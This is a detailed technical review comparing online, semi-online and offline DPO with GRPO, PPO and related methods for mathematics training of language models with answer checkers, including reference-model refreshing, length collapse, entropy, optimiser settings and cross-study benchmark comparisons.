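Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on each test. The gap between offline DPO and the other trained models is clearest on the NuminaMath test, which has the most problems. GRPO scored lowest of the other four models on that test but still beat offline DPO by 2.4 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 67.2% on MATH-500. Online DPO closed more than half of the gap between the 8B and 70B models on that test.

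The scores in the last four rows are too close to rank, spanning 1.7 points on MATH-500, 0.8 on NuminaMath and 3.7 on AMC23. If two scores each have a standard error of 1.2 points, the standard error of their difference is about 1.7, so the widest gap on MATH-500 is about one standard error. If a lag of up to 100 updates hurt DPO, accuracy should fall as $s$ rises, but $s = 100$ scored highest on MATH-500 and AMC23, and $s = 10$ scored lowest on both. Lanchantin and colleagues describe online DPO as marginally better than GRPO, but online DPO led by only 0.6 and 0.8 points on the two larger tests and trailed by 0.7 on AMC23, so the result is better read as a tie.

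The reported errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points come from sampling 50 solutions per problem from each trained model, not from repeating the training. They look too large to be standard errors of a 50-run average. For a model with 58% accuracy on 500 problems, the score on a single evaluation run has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so random decoding can give the average of 50 runs a standard error of at most 0.3 points. The reported errors are closer to the spread of single runs. The 1.7-point gap between $s = 100$ and $s = 10$ may therefore be a real difference between those two trained models on these problems. Even then, it couldn't be attributed to the sampling interval, because each setting has only one reported training run.

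Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, which they attribute to their computing budget. A model that solves far more or far fewer of the problems at the start would produce a different share of mixed groups, and the methods might not perform equally well.

### Online DPO with a moving reference

GRPO and DPO differed in their settings as well as their losses. GRPO kept a KL penalty towards the starting model, with weight 0.001, throughout training. Online and semi-online DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, updated the reference model whenever they updated the copy that generated answers. Only offline DPO kept the starting model as its reference.

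At $s = 1$, if the reference becomes a copy of the policy after every update, every margin is zero whenever the trainer computes a gradient. The loss therefore stays at $\log 2$, about 0.69, however much the model learns. Each pair also keeps its full weight of 0.05, whereas DPO normally reduces a pair's weight as its margin grows. Each update is then a policy-gradient step on one right and one wrong response, much like GRPO with two responses.

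Some differences from Meta's GRPO remain. Online DPO gives every mixed prompt the same weight, whereas GRPO without division by the standard deviation weights a prompt by $p(1-p)$. Online DPO also trains on two responses instead of eight, and nothing in its loss pulls the policy back to the starting model. Still, the updates are close enough that similar accuracy is less surprising than it would seem from the methods' names. The run at $s = 100$, which did just as well, is a better test of the DPO loss itself because the policy moves up to 99 updates away from its reference between refreshes.

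The moving reference also complicates the comparison with offline DPO. Going from offline training to $s = 100$ makes both the responses and the reference newer, and the experiment has no run that separates their contributions to the 5.2-point gain on MATH-500.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, varied how often they refreshed the reference model while training an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 9,000 mathematics pairs. With a frozen reference, the best accuracy was 50%. Refreshing it every 2,000 updates raised this to 68%, and every 200 updates to 73%. SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, reached 75%. They attribute the gains from refreshing to a stronger gradient, which weakens as margins grow and is restored by each refresh.

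The measure appears to be preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the right response a higher probability than the wrong one. A model can improve at this without solving more problems. On AIME 2024, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between the margin and answer accuracy. A newer reference may therefore explain part of Meta's gain over offline DPO, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

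*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) had already described two ways to update the reference during training. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every set number of steps, while a soft update blends a little of the policy into it at every step. Meta used hard updates. A fixed reference is meant to keep training stable, but *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that it may also limit how good the policy can get.

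*TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that if noisy preferences have distorted the policy, using it as the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective. This risk should be smaller with a checker, because its verdicts are more consistent than human preferences. In Meta's mathematics runs, refreshing the reference at every update did no visible harm, and not refreshing it caused problems.

### Why responses became too short

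When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on mathematics without updating the reference model, the responses became very short and validation accuracy fell. They attribute this to the model's early responses, whose lengths formed two clusters, one very short and one very long. The short responses were more often correct.

The collapse then reinforces itself. Early in training, a randomly picked correct response tends to be shorter than a wrong one, so DPO makes short responses more probable. When the copy of the model that generates responses is updated, it writes more short ones, and the next training pairs are drawn from these. Eventually the model leaves out reasoning it needs. Lanchantin and colleagues report that faster training also raised the risk of collapse. The 2,048-token limit may have contributed by cutting off long responses before they reached an answer, so that they were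 marked wrong.

With a refreshed reference, training stayed stable and responses gradually grew longer. The study doesn't establish why, but less noisy gradients are one possibility. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that log-ratios grow large when the policy has moved far from an old reference, which makes gradients noisy. It also warns that refreshing too often can hinder convergence, so it refreshes only when the KL divergence passes a threshold. DPO's fading weight is not an obvious cause of the difference. Once the policy favours short responses more than its reference does, a pair with a long right response and a short wrong one has a negative margin, so DPO gives that pair more weight, which should push length back up.

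A fixed reference did not cause the same failure on chat prompts scored by a learned reward model. Online DPO with a fixed reference won 83.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test judged by GPT-4, compared with 75.2% for GRPO and 53.2% for offline DPO. The longest semi-online interval on this task was $s = 10$, because 32 updates covered all 1,000 training prompts and $s = 100$ was too unstable with the task's settings.

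In mathematics, online DPO matched GRPO only in the version that refreshed its reference at every update, which made it nearly a policy-gradient method. Online DPO collapsed when its reference stayed fixed at the starting model, a setup closer to the original derivation.

### Falling entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged it over every token in the responses generated during training. This average fell substantially in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO, even when response length stayed stable.

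Measured entropy did not fall with offline DPO, but all the responses used came from the starting model, so the measurement could not detect a change in the trained policy. These results therefore don't show that sampling less often keeps entropy high.

A model should lose some entropy as it learns which steps work, because it becomes more certain of them. But its attempts at a problem also become more alike. If all eight use the same method, they are less likely to include both correct and incorrect answers. A drop in entropy can therefore reduce the number of useful prompts even while accuracy is still rising.

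To counter the fall in entropy, Lanchantin and colleagues added a term to the DPO objective that rewards higher entropy, with weights from 0.0001 to 0.0005. They tried it at several sampling intervals and found no simple setting that kept entropy stable throughout training. Entropy fell in the same way under both losses, so the fall is no reason to prefer either one.

### Sudden divergence and Adam's epsilon

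DPO training also diverged suddenly in many runs. Raising a constant in the Adam optimiser, called epsilon, made this less common. Adam keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $\hat{v}$ of its square, and changes the parameter by

$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

Adam's epsilon is usually tiny, often $10^{-8}$, and mainly prevents division by zero. With a value this small, Adam takes steps of nearly the same size whether gradients are large or small. If a parameter's gradient stays at $10^{-6}$, the step is 99% of the learning rate with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, but 1% with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the value Meta used for mathematics.

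Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the small epsilon caused problems where the loss was nearly flat. Gradients there are close to zero and consist largely of noise, but Adam scales them up into steps of ordinary size. A larger epsilon keeps those steps small but also slows learning, which a developer can offset with a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping.

The change affects the comparison with GRPO because, with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, Adam often no longer cancels a constant factor in the loss, such as DPO's $\beta$. Meta clipped gradients at 1.0. If that limit applies to the norm of the whole gradient, then across 8 billion parameters the root-mean-square gradient per parameter is at most about $10^{-5}$, a tenth of epsilon. In that range, larger gradients produce larger steps, up to the clipping limit. DPO and GRPO used the same learning rate, epsilon and clipping, but their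 gradients may have differed in size, so one method may have trained faster than the other. Searching over learning rates for each method would have made the test fairer.

### Group size and added loss terms

The tie with GRPO also depends on the number of responses GRPO uses. GRPO scored 55.7% on MATH-500 with four responses per prompt, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with 12. The ranking was the same on the NuminaMath test, at 37.7%, 38.8% and 38.4%. Online DPO scored three points higher than the four-response run on MATH-500.

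One likely reason is that smaller groups less often contain both correct and incorrect responses. On a problem with a 20% solve rate, 59% of groups of four are mixed in this way, compared with 83% of groups of eight. The runs did not all generate the same total number of responses, so they can't show whether the gain from four to eight was worth the extra sampling.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested GroupDPO, which averages the DPO loss over every pairing of a right and a wrong response to a prompt. Validation accuracy did not change substantially compared with using one random pair.

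In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) found a benefit from the same loss. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no earlier instruction training, on mathematics problems with an answer checker and eight fresh responses per problem. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 43.5% with one random pair and 45.9% with all pairs. Three other losses that used the whole group also beat the single pair. The gains are small, and the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which favours runs that fluctuate more.

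The two studies also got different results from the added likelihood term that Pang and colleagues had found important in iterative DPO. In Meta's experiment, it did not improve online or semi-online DPO. Leng and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy from 43.5% to 45.7% with one pair and from 45.9% to 46.6% with all pairs, and that it prevented some runs from collapsing after early gains.

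A plausible explanation is that the term helps when chosen responses would otherwise lose probability. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in that probability, so the term had little to correct. Leng and colleagues saw a fall without the term, but they measured it in offline training on a different model. Their online runs also used a much larger $\beta$ of 5, divided log-probabilities by response length and started from a base model. Any of these differences could explain why they saw a benefit that Meta did not.

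Lanchantin and colleagues also added the GRPO loss, multiplied by 0.01 or 0.001, to GroupDPO. Neither validation accuracy nor entropy changed substantially, but such small multipliers left little room for change. If two of eight responses are right and the policy equals its reference, the GRPO loss as they write it, which sums over the group, gives the right-minus-wrong difference a weight of 1.5. The larger multiplier reduces this to 0.015, while GroupDPO already gives the same difference a weight of 0.05. The extra term only lengthens the step for that prompt, so the result is weak evidence about more evenly balanced mixtures.

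### What pairs and semi-online sampling save

DPO computes gradients for two responses per prompt, while GRPO computes them for a whole group. Lanchantin and colleagues argue that this reduces GPU memory use and makes DPO easier to scale when hardware is limited. The amount of memory saved depends on the software. GRPO's advantages are calculated before the gradients, so a trainer can process one response at a time and add up the gradients, which takes more time but little more memory.

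GroupDPO is harder to process one response at a time because each response's weight depends on the others in its group. Leng and colleagues solved this with an extra pass through the model that computes the weights without storing anything for the gradient. The trainer can then process each response separately, and peak memory hardly grows with group size.

The more dependable benefit of training on a pair is less computation during the update, and this isn't exclusive to DPO. *BPPO* (2026) applies GRPO-style updates to one selected pair from each group and uses only the opening part of each response. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this matched full GRPO on several mathematics tests and substantially reduced the time spent on updates. Selecting a pair does not reduce the number of responses the model has to generate, because the checker picks the right and wrong responses from a group.

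Semi-online sampling reduces the time machines spend waiting for one another without changing the number of responses generated. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* describes how, in synchronous training, the optimiser is idle until the responses are ready, and generation takes up most of the running time. At $s = 100$, the generating machines can process the 6,400 prompts of an interval in parallel while the optimiser trains on finished batches.

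Meta's study reports accuracy at $s = 100$ but no running times for the different intervals, so the speed-up is unmeasured. Lanchantin and colleagues expect it to grow with $s$ and to depend on the software. It should matter most for large models and long responses, where generation is slowest.

The accuracy result is also least certain to hold for long responses. Meta capped responses at 2,048 tokens and did not ask for a separate section of extended thinking, whereas reasoning models can write many times as much. DPO's margins grow with response length, so a model that writes 20,000 tokens could saturate DPO's weights well before the next refresh at $s = 100$, even though the 8-billion-parameter model showed no loss of accuracy with its shorter solutions.

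## Iterative DPO, PPO and GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Iterative DPO usually samples new responses once per round, far less often than the schedules at which Lanchantin and colleagues found DPO about equal to GRPO. Three studies from early 2025 compared iterative DPO with policy-gradient training on an answer checker. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics but not yet tuned to follow instructions.

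The studies disagree about how well iterative DPO performs. The February study found it almost five points behind PPO, unless the model had some supervised training first. In March, the developers of DPO-VP reported parity with policy-gradient training with much less compute. In April, Xiong and colleagues ranked iterative DPO last of six methods, behind even RAFT, which learns only from correct responses. The DPO models scored almost the same on the tests that the studies share. Most of the disagreement comes from which models they were compared with and from two very small tests.

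### Online-DPO-R1 and the supervised warm-up

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, several groups used PPO to reproduce its style of training on small models. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether simpler methods would do as well. They took problems from the MATH training set and NuminaMath and scored responses with rules modelled on DeepSeek's, without a learned reward model. In each round, they paired the highest-scoring response to each problem with the lowest-scoring one.

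When rewards are only 1 or 0, pairing the best response with the worst means pairing a correct response with an incorrect one. DeepSeek-style rules can also score format, so the lowest-scoring response may be one that never states a final answer. Such a pair teaches the model not only to get its solutions right but also to finish them, which a base model without instruction tuning often still has to learn.

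The page for the released models, RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, gives the accuracies below, in percent. The last column averages only MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Training | AIME24 | AMC23 | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | All five | Three larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.7 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 27.2 |
| RAFT | 20.0 | 55.0 | 77.6 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 | 48.9 |
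| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 62.5 | 76.8 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 62.5 | 79.4 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Supervised warm-up only | 20.0 | 62.5 | 73.2 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Warm-up, then iterative DPO | 30.0 | 62.5 | 84.4 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

PPO beat iterative DPO by 4.8 points on average over the five tests, but 3.3 of those points came from AIME24, where PPO solved 13 of the 30 problems and DPO solved eight. On the three larger tests, PPO led by 2.5 points. DPO beat RAFT overall only because of the two smaller tests, as RAFT was 0.4 points ahead on the larger ones.

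The warm-up was a stage of supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions before DPO began. With it, iterative DPO matched PPO's five-test average and did better on the larger tests. But the PPO model had no warm-up and was trained only on the checker's verdicts. The warm-up alone raised the average from 30.2% to 44.4%, and DPO then added 7.4 points. A fair comparison would have also started PPO from the warmed-up model. The result does show that 47.0%, the average without the warm-up, was not the limit for the DPO loss, because the same recipe scored higher from a better starting model.

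### DPO-VP and the claim of parity

The DPO-VP run used only 8,000 problems and lasted six rounds. The sampling temperature rose from 0.7 in the early rounds to 1.2 in the late ones. Sampling software divides the model's scores for each possible next token by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Sampling at 1.2 partly offsets the fall in entropy during training, and the more varied answers yield more preference pairs.

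DPO can use these responses without adjustment, but in PPO or GRPO, changing the temperature introduces some bias unless the ratio $\rho_t$ accounts for the change.

DPO-VP averaged 48.2% on the same five tests. Its developers compared it with two models that other groups had trained from the same base by policy gradients on a checker's verdicts: SimpleRL-Zero, which averaged 48.8%, and PURE-VR, which averaged 47.7%. On the three larger tests, PURE-VR averaged 52.8%, SimpleRL-Zero 49.4% and DPO-VP 49.0%. PURE-VR fell behind overall only because of AMC23 and AIME24, where it averaged about 40% and DPO-VP about 47%, a difference of roughly five problems out of 70.

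A five-test average gives those 70 problems 40% of the weight and the more than 1,400 problems in the other three tests 60%. If each model attempts every problem once, adding the small tests raises the standard error from about 1.3 points for the three-test average to 2.4 for the five-test average. DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero are too close to separate on either average. PURE-VR leads DPO-VP by 3.8 points on the larger tests, about twice the standard error of a difference between two models, so parity between them is doubtful.

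The scores also depend on who measures them. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the published models or retrained them from the official code. Its five-test averages were 46.9% for DPO-VP, 45.7% for SimpleRL-Zero and 45.0% for the Online-DPO-R1 model without warm-up, but SimpleRL-Zero was again ahead of DPO-VP on the three larger tests, by 50.4% to 48.4%. PURE-VR averaged only 37.6%, ten points below its earlier result. An unsuitable prompt or faulty retraining could cause such a drop.

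Even if the scores were exact, they would not isolate the effect of the loss, because the three groups used different software and settings. Nobody ran PPO or GRPO in DPO-VP's own code with its 8,000 problems and six rounds.

The same recipe barely improved Llama 3.1 8B in a single round. One round is a weak test of a method meant for several, and in Meta's experiment Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained six points on MATH-500 even from offline DPO. Still, DPO-VP's main result may depend a good deal on a base model that responds unusually well to training on mathematics.

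### What the hardware figures compare

DPO-VP trained on four A800 GPUs in under a day (less than 4 GPU-days), while SimpleRL-Zero trained on 32 H100s for a day and a half (48 GPU-days). The difference in compute is even larger, because an H100's peak speed is about three times that of an A800.

PURE-VR trained for one day on eight A100s, which calculate as fast as A800s, for a total of 8 GPU-days. A policy-gradient method therefore produced a model at least as good on the larger tests with roughly twice DPO-VP's GPU time. The twelvefold difference from SimpleRL-Zero reflects how that group organised its training more than it reflects PPO. Liu and colleagues list DPO-VP at three days on a single A100, which agrees with the developers' figure. This suggests a practical advantage, since a developer can run the whole recipe on one 80-gigabyte GPU by alternating between generating responses and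 training on them.

An older study, *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024), timed the methods on identical machines. On four H100s, DPO-based training finished in under 16 hours, while PPO and GRPO needed over 40 hours. This factor of at least 2.5 is close to the one between DPO-VP and PURE-VR. The rewards combined answer labels with a learned model's scores for individual reasoning steps, so the experiment did not test a checker alone. Like the other figures, these are times to complete a run, not to reach the same accuracy.

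### Six methods in April 2025

Xiong and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on NuminaMath, which has roughly 860,000 problems. Each iteration of RAFT and GRPO used 1,024 prompts with four responses per prompt, each up to 4,096 tokens long.

Two additional methods help separate the effects of GRPO's components. Reinforce is a plain policy gradient that weights each response by its reward, 1 or −1, and subtracts no baseline. Like RAFT, RAFT++ trains only on correct responses, but it adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The table gives accuracy in percent. The averages cover MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

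| Method | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average, Qwen | Average, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 75.7 | 30.5 | 38.3 | 48.2 | – |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| PPO | 79.6 | 34.8 | 41.1 | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| RAFT++ | 80.5 | 35.8 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Reinforce | 80.6 | 36.1 | 42.1 | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 53.9 | 29.4 |

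Iterative DPO scored 5.7 points below GRPO, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. It scored below GRPO on all three tests and below RAFT on two of them.

The comparison is weaker on the DPO side than the table suggests. Xiong and colleagues ran the policy-gradient methods in the verl framework, mostly with its recommended settings, and gave RAFT the same settings as GRPO. They ran iterative DPO only on Qwen, using the Online-DPO-R1 code. Their DPO scores are within about a point of the February ones on all three tests, and three researchers worked on both projects. The April study therefore tests much the same DPO recipe against stronger alternatives and is not a second, independent measurement of iterative DPO.

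### Prompts with only wrong responses

Xiong and colleagues used the Llama model to find out why GRPO beat Reinforce by six points. They suspected that the cause was prompts on which every response fails. Reinforce gives each of those responses a weight of −1 and makes all of them less likely, with no correct response to favour. On a problem that the model never solves, these updates cancel on average, because $g(y)$ averages to zero over all the policy's responses. The update from any particular four responses still changes the model, so the prompt adds only noise.

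Discarding prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong improved the training reward more than any other single change to Reinforce, while discarding those whose answers were all right had little effect. Discarding both kinds gave a slightly higher reward and a steadier entropy. Xiong and colleagues call this version Reinforce-Rej and propose it as a simple alternative to GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation as well added almost nothing.

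The problem should be worse for a weak model, which fits the results. At a 14% solve rate, 55% of groups of four are all wrong, compared with 6% at a 50% solve rate. Reinforce trailed GRPO by six points on Llama, which started at an average of 14%, but by only one point on Qwen.

One ablation by Xiong and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives every response in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, so it should protect the model as well as discarding the prompt does. But subtracting the mean alone did not improve the reward, and it moved the policy further from its starting point. GRPO also subtracts the mean, so the all-wrong prompts can't fully explain its lead over Reinforce.

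Nor can they explain why iterative DPO did badly, since with 0/1 rewards it already skips the prompts that harmed Reinforce.

### Training without wrong responses

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed sharply after about 100 iterations. GRPO then overtook it and finished 1.4 points ahead on Qwen and 1.9 on Llama. Entropy fell much faster in the RAFT++ runs. A method that only raises the probability of accepted responses soon concentrates on a few ways of solving each problem and then rarely finds new ones. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong responses matter mainly because they keep the policy exploring.

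Xiong and colleagues also changed the clipping rule to let the ratio $\rho_t$ rise by up to 20% but fall by only 10%, which gives unlikely tokens more room to become common. On Llama, this kept the entropy of RAFT++ steadier and improved its later training.

These results make DPO's low score harder to explain. DPO learns from wrong responses and RAFT doesn't, but RAFT did slightly better on the larger tests in both February and April. Some other part of the DPO recipe must have lowered accuracy by at least as much as learning from wrong responses raised it.

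Moving from RAFT to RAFT++ raised the average on Qwen by 2.6 points, more than the remaining gap to GRPO, without adding any information from the checker. The gain seems to have come from controlling how far each batch could move the policy. When Xiong and colleagues kept the importance ratio but removed the clipping, the result was worse than plain RAFT. Iterative DPO trains on each round's responses without the ratio or clipping, so nothing limits how much the probabilities of individual tokens change.

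### The same three tests across the studies

MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench appear in all the comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their average puts the results on a common scale.

| Comparison | Iterative DPO | Policy-gradient methods |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, February | 48.5 | PPO 51.1 |
| DPO-VP's developers, March | 49.0 | SimpleRL-Zero 49.4, PURE-VR 52.8 |
| Xiong and colleagues, April | 48.2 | PPO 51.8, Reinforce 52.9, GRPO 53.9 |
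| Liu and colleagues, re-evaluation | DPO-VP 48.4, Online-DPO-R1 47.3 | SimpleRL-Zero 50.4, PURE-VR 38.2 |

Iterative DPO without a warm-up scored between 47% and 49% each time, although DPO-VP used far fewer problems than NuminaMath offers. Apart from the re-evaluated PURE-VR, the policy-gradient models scored between 49% and 54%. DPO-VP appeared to match policy-gradient training largely because SimpleRL-Zero was the weakest of these models. Xiong and colleagues found a large gap because their GRPO run was the strongest. Iterative DPO typically scores two to four points lower than policy-gradient training.

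All of these models scored far higher than the base model, but the base model's score is uncertain. On MATH-500, Xiong and colleagues measured it at 41.3%, RLHFlow at 52.4% and Liu and colleagues at 66.2%. The weights are the same, so the 25-point spread comes entirely from differences in evaluation, such as prompt format and sampling temperature. Much of the apparent gain from any method may come from the model learning to answer in the format the test expects. Iterative DPO achieved 81% of GRPO's gain in the April study, but if any method could teach the format easily, that figure overstates how close iterative DPO came to GRPO on the rest.

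### Rounds, pairs and tuning

Evaluation settings could also hurt one method more than another, because a model trained with one prompt format may score lower when tested with a different one. In April, only the DPO model came from separate software. But PPO also beat DPO in February, when one project released both models, so a mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason PPO beat DPO in April.

The number of rounds is a better candidate. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three rounds of a modified iterative DPO, and its average score on the five tests was 42.1% after the first round, 46.2% after the second and 47.8% after the third. The third round still helped, though less than the second. Their modification, LoRR, trains on each batch of problems several times. To prevent overfitting, it periodically moves some of the model's weights halfway back to their starting values, mixes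 older responses with new ones, and adds a supervised loss on the chosen responses.

LoRR's final score is slightly above the 46.9% that Liu and colleagues measured for DPO-VP and the 45.7% they measured for SimpleRL-Zero. LoRR chose its pairs with a learned reward model, ArmoRM, rather than a checker, so its score does not settle how DPO compares with PPO when both use the same checker. LoRR also differs from standard DPO in using a supervised loss.

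A side experiment by Liu and colleagues gives more direct evidence on the effect of round length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO for 200 updates on one small batch before giving it the rest of the data. In mathematics, it never caught up with a model that had seen each batch once. Though extreme, this case suggests that long training on old responses can do damage that later training on fresher data won't undo. Meta's runs fit this explanation, since DPO kept pace with GRPO when new responses arrived at least every 100 updates.

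Training on one pair per prompt probably matters less. In the April study, GRPO learned from all four responses and DPO from two. But Leng and colleagues gained only 2.4 points by using every possible pair, and Meta's experiment showed no clear gain, so using one pair could explain at most part of a 5.7-point gap.

The effect of tuning on these comparisons remains unknown, because none of the three studies reports a search over $\beta$ and the learning rate for DPO alongside an equal search for the methods compared with it. Training choices other than the loss can also change the score, as warm-up added 4.8 points to the five-test average, the same gain as switching from DPO to PPO.

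### MARGE's comparison on other models

In a later paper, *MARGE*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DPO and GRPO with the same library, TRL, which removes the difference in software between them, but they used other starting models. Both methods trained on about 8,500 questions, with a reward only for correct answers. They trained PPO with different software and tuned some of its settings separately. All runs could make up to ten passes through the questions, with early stopping. The table gives accuracy on the full MATH test set.

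| Starting model | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 53.2 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.7 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.3 | 75.0 | – | 76.2 |

On MATH, GRPO beat DPO on all four models, by 0.9 to 4.1 points. Gao and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, CollegeMath and OlympiadBench, and GRPO beat DPO in 13 of the 16 comparisons across the four tests. Its lead on MATH is close to the two-to-four-point gap on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes it less likely that separate software caused the whole gap there. PPO beat DPO by less, 0.1 to 1.5 points on MATH. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little from any method, so the DPO-VP recipe's weak result on Llama need not reflect a fault in DPO.

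DPO used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and batches of 256, while GRPO used $10^{-6}$ and batches of 1,024. Gao and colleagues evaluated every model three times but don't report repeated training runs.

They also trained the methods on more responses to the same questions, which lowered DPO's accuracy and left that of a Reinforce-type policy gradient unchanged. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, DPO scored 57.2% on MATH with a sixteenth of the largest amount of generated data, but only 51.4% with all of it, which is below the untrained model. The policy gradient scored 59.8% both with two-fifths of the data and with all of it.

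Gao and colleagues blame spurious correlations. When whole solutions are paired at random, many steps in the rejected solution are correct, and DPO makes them less likely along with the mistake. Adding more such pairs strengthens this effect. Another possible cause is that the responses become outdated during training. If extra pairs for each question mean more updates before the next round, the policy moves further from the model that generated the responses.

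MARGE changes how the model explores by taking one earlier solution to each problem, cutting it at several points and having the model write eight continuations from each cut. It starts from a right solution on hard problems, to make success more likely, and from a wrong one on easy problems, to make failure more likely. This produces more groups that contain both right and wrong solutions. Because the continuations share an opening, the trainer can also trace the difference in verdict to the later steps. MARGE requires about 3.3 times as much generation and training on Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

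When Gao and colleagues combined this exploration with both losses, MATH scores rose from 57.2% to 59.9% for DPO and from 59.9% to 61.1% for the policy gradient. Better training data therefore cut DPO's deficit on this model by more than half, from 2.7 points to 1.2, without a change to the loss.

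## Offline DPO against GRPO in two small-budget studies of 2026

Two studies from 2026 collected pairs only once, trained DPO on them with no further sampling, and compared the result with GRPO, but they disagree about which method does better. Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, found plain offline DPO 4.6 points ahead of GRPO on competition problems. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found plain offline DPO 8.9 points behind a GRPO variant on grade-school problems. Both studies used one or two GPUs per run, and both reported a much lower score for an untrained model than other researchers did. Comparing the methods therefore requires knowing how much of each gain came from learning to finish a response or to format an answer.

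### One collection of pairs after a short GRPO run

Verma and Ravindran call their method G2D, for "GRPO to DPO". They first train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for $K$ updates, using two responses per prompt. They then freeze that model, sample eight responses to each of 1,500 MATH problems and score them with Math-Verify. Each problem with both correct and incorrect responses provides one pair, for about 700 in total. They train a fresh copy of the original model on these pairs for three epochs with the standard DPO loss. At $K = 0$, the pairs come from the original model's responses, and the method is ordinary offline DPO.

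Because DPO always starts from the same weights, any difference between values of $K$ must come from the pairs. The fixed starting point also distinguishes G2D from iterative DPO, which continues training the model that generated the pairs. Verma and Ravindran ran neither iterative DPO nor a version that continued from the GRPO model, so their results don't show whether discarding the GRPO weights helps.

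All their runs used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, so each run fitted on one A100. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent and the reported GPU-hours.

| Training | Qwen accuracy | Qwen GPU-hours | Llama accuracy | Llama GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | – | 45.8 | – |
| Offline DPO ($K = 0$) | 56.2 | 2.2 | 47.1 | 2.6 |
| G2D, $K = 150$ | 62.4 | 3.8 | 46.4 | 4.5 |
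| G2D, $K = 300$ | 59.2 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 7.8 |
| G2D, $K = 500$ | 58.5 | 10.4 | 49.4 | 11.4 |
| G2D, $K = 700$ | 56.4 | 14.5 | 49.2 | 16.8 |
| G2D, $K = 1000$ | 57.6 | 20.8 | 47.9 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, two responses | 51.6 | 26.6 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| GRPO, four responses | 53.2 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 54.2 |

On Qwen, the best G2D model beat two-response GRPO by 10.8 points in about a seventh of the GPU time. On Llama, the best G2D model beat four-response GRPO by only 1.9 points and needed 500 GRPO updates first. With 150 updates, G2D scored slightly below plain offline DPO. Verma and Ravindran attribute the need for more updates to answer format. Math-Verify could not extract an answer from about 30% of the untrained Llama's responses, so some correct solutions were labelled as rejected. Longer GRPO training made the answers easier to extract.

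### Why the GRPO baseline was weak

Verma and Ravindran cut GRPO's training responses at 384 tokens, an unusually tight limit, but allowed 512 for Qwen and 896 for Llama when they collected the DPO pairs. A correct solution that needs 450 tokens therefore gets no reward under GRPO but can still become a chosen response for DPO. About 52% of the Llama responses that lacked a boxed answer at 384 tokens had stopped in the middle of their reasoning. They suspect that this limit held GRPO back, and they leave a run with longer responses to later work. They also acknowledge that GRPO typically uses 16 responses per prompt, which was more than their budget allowed.

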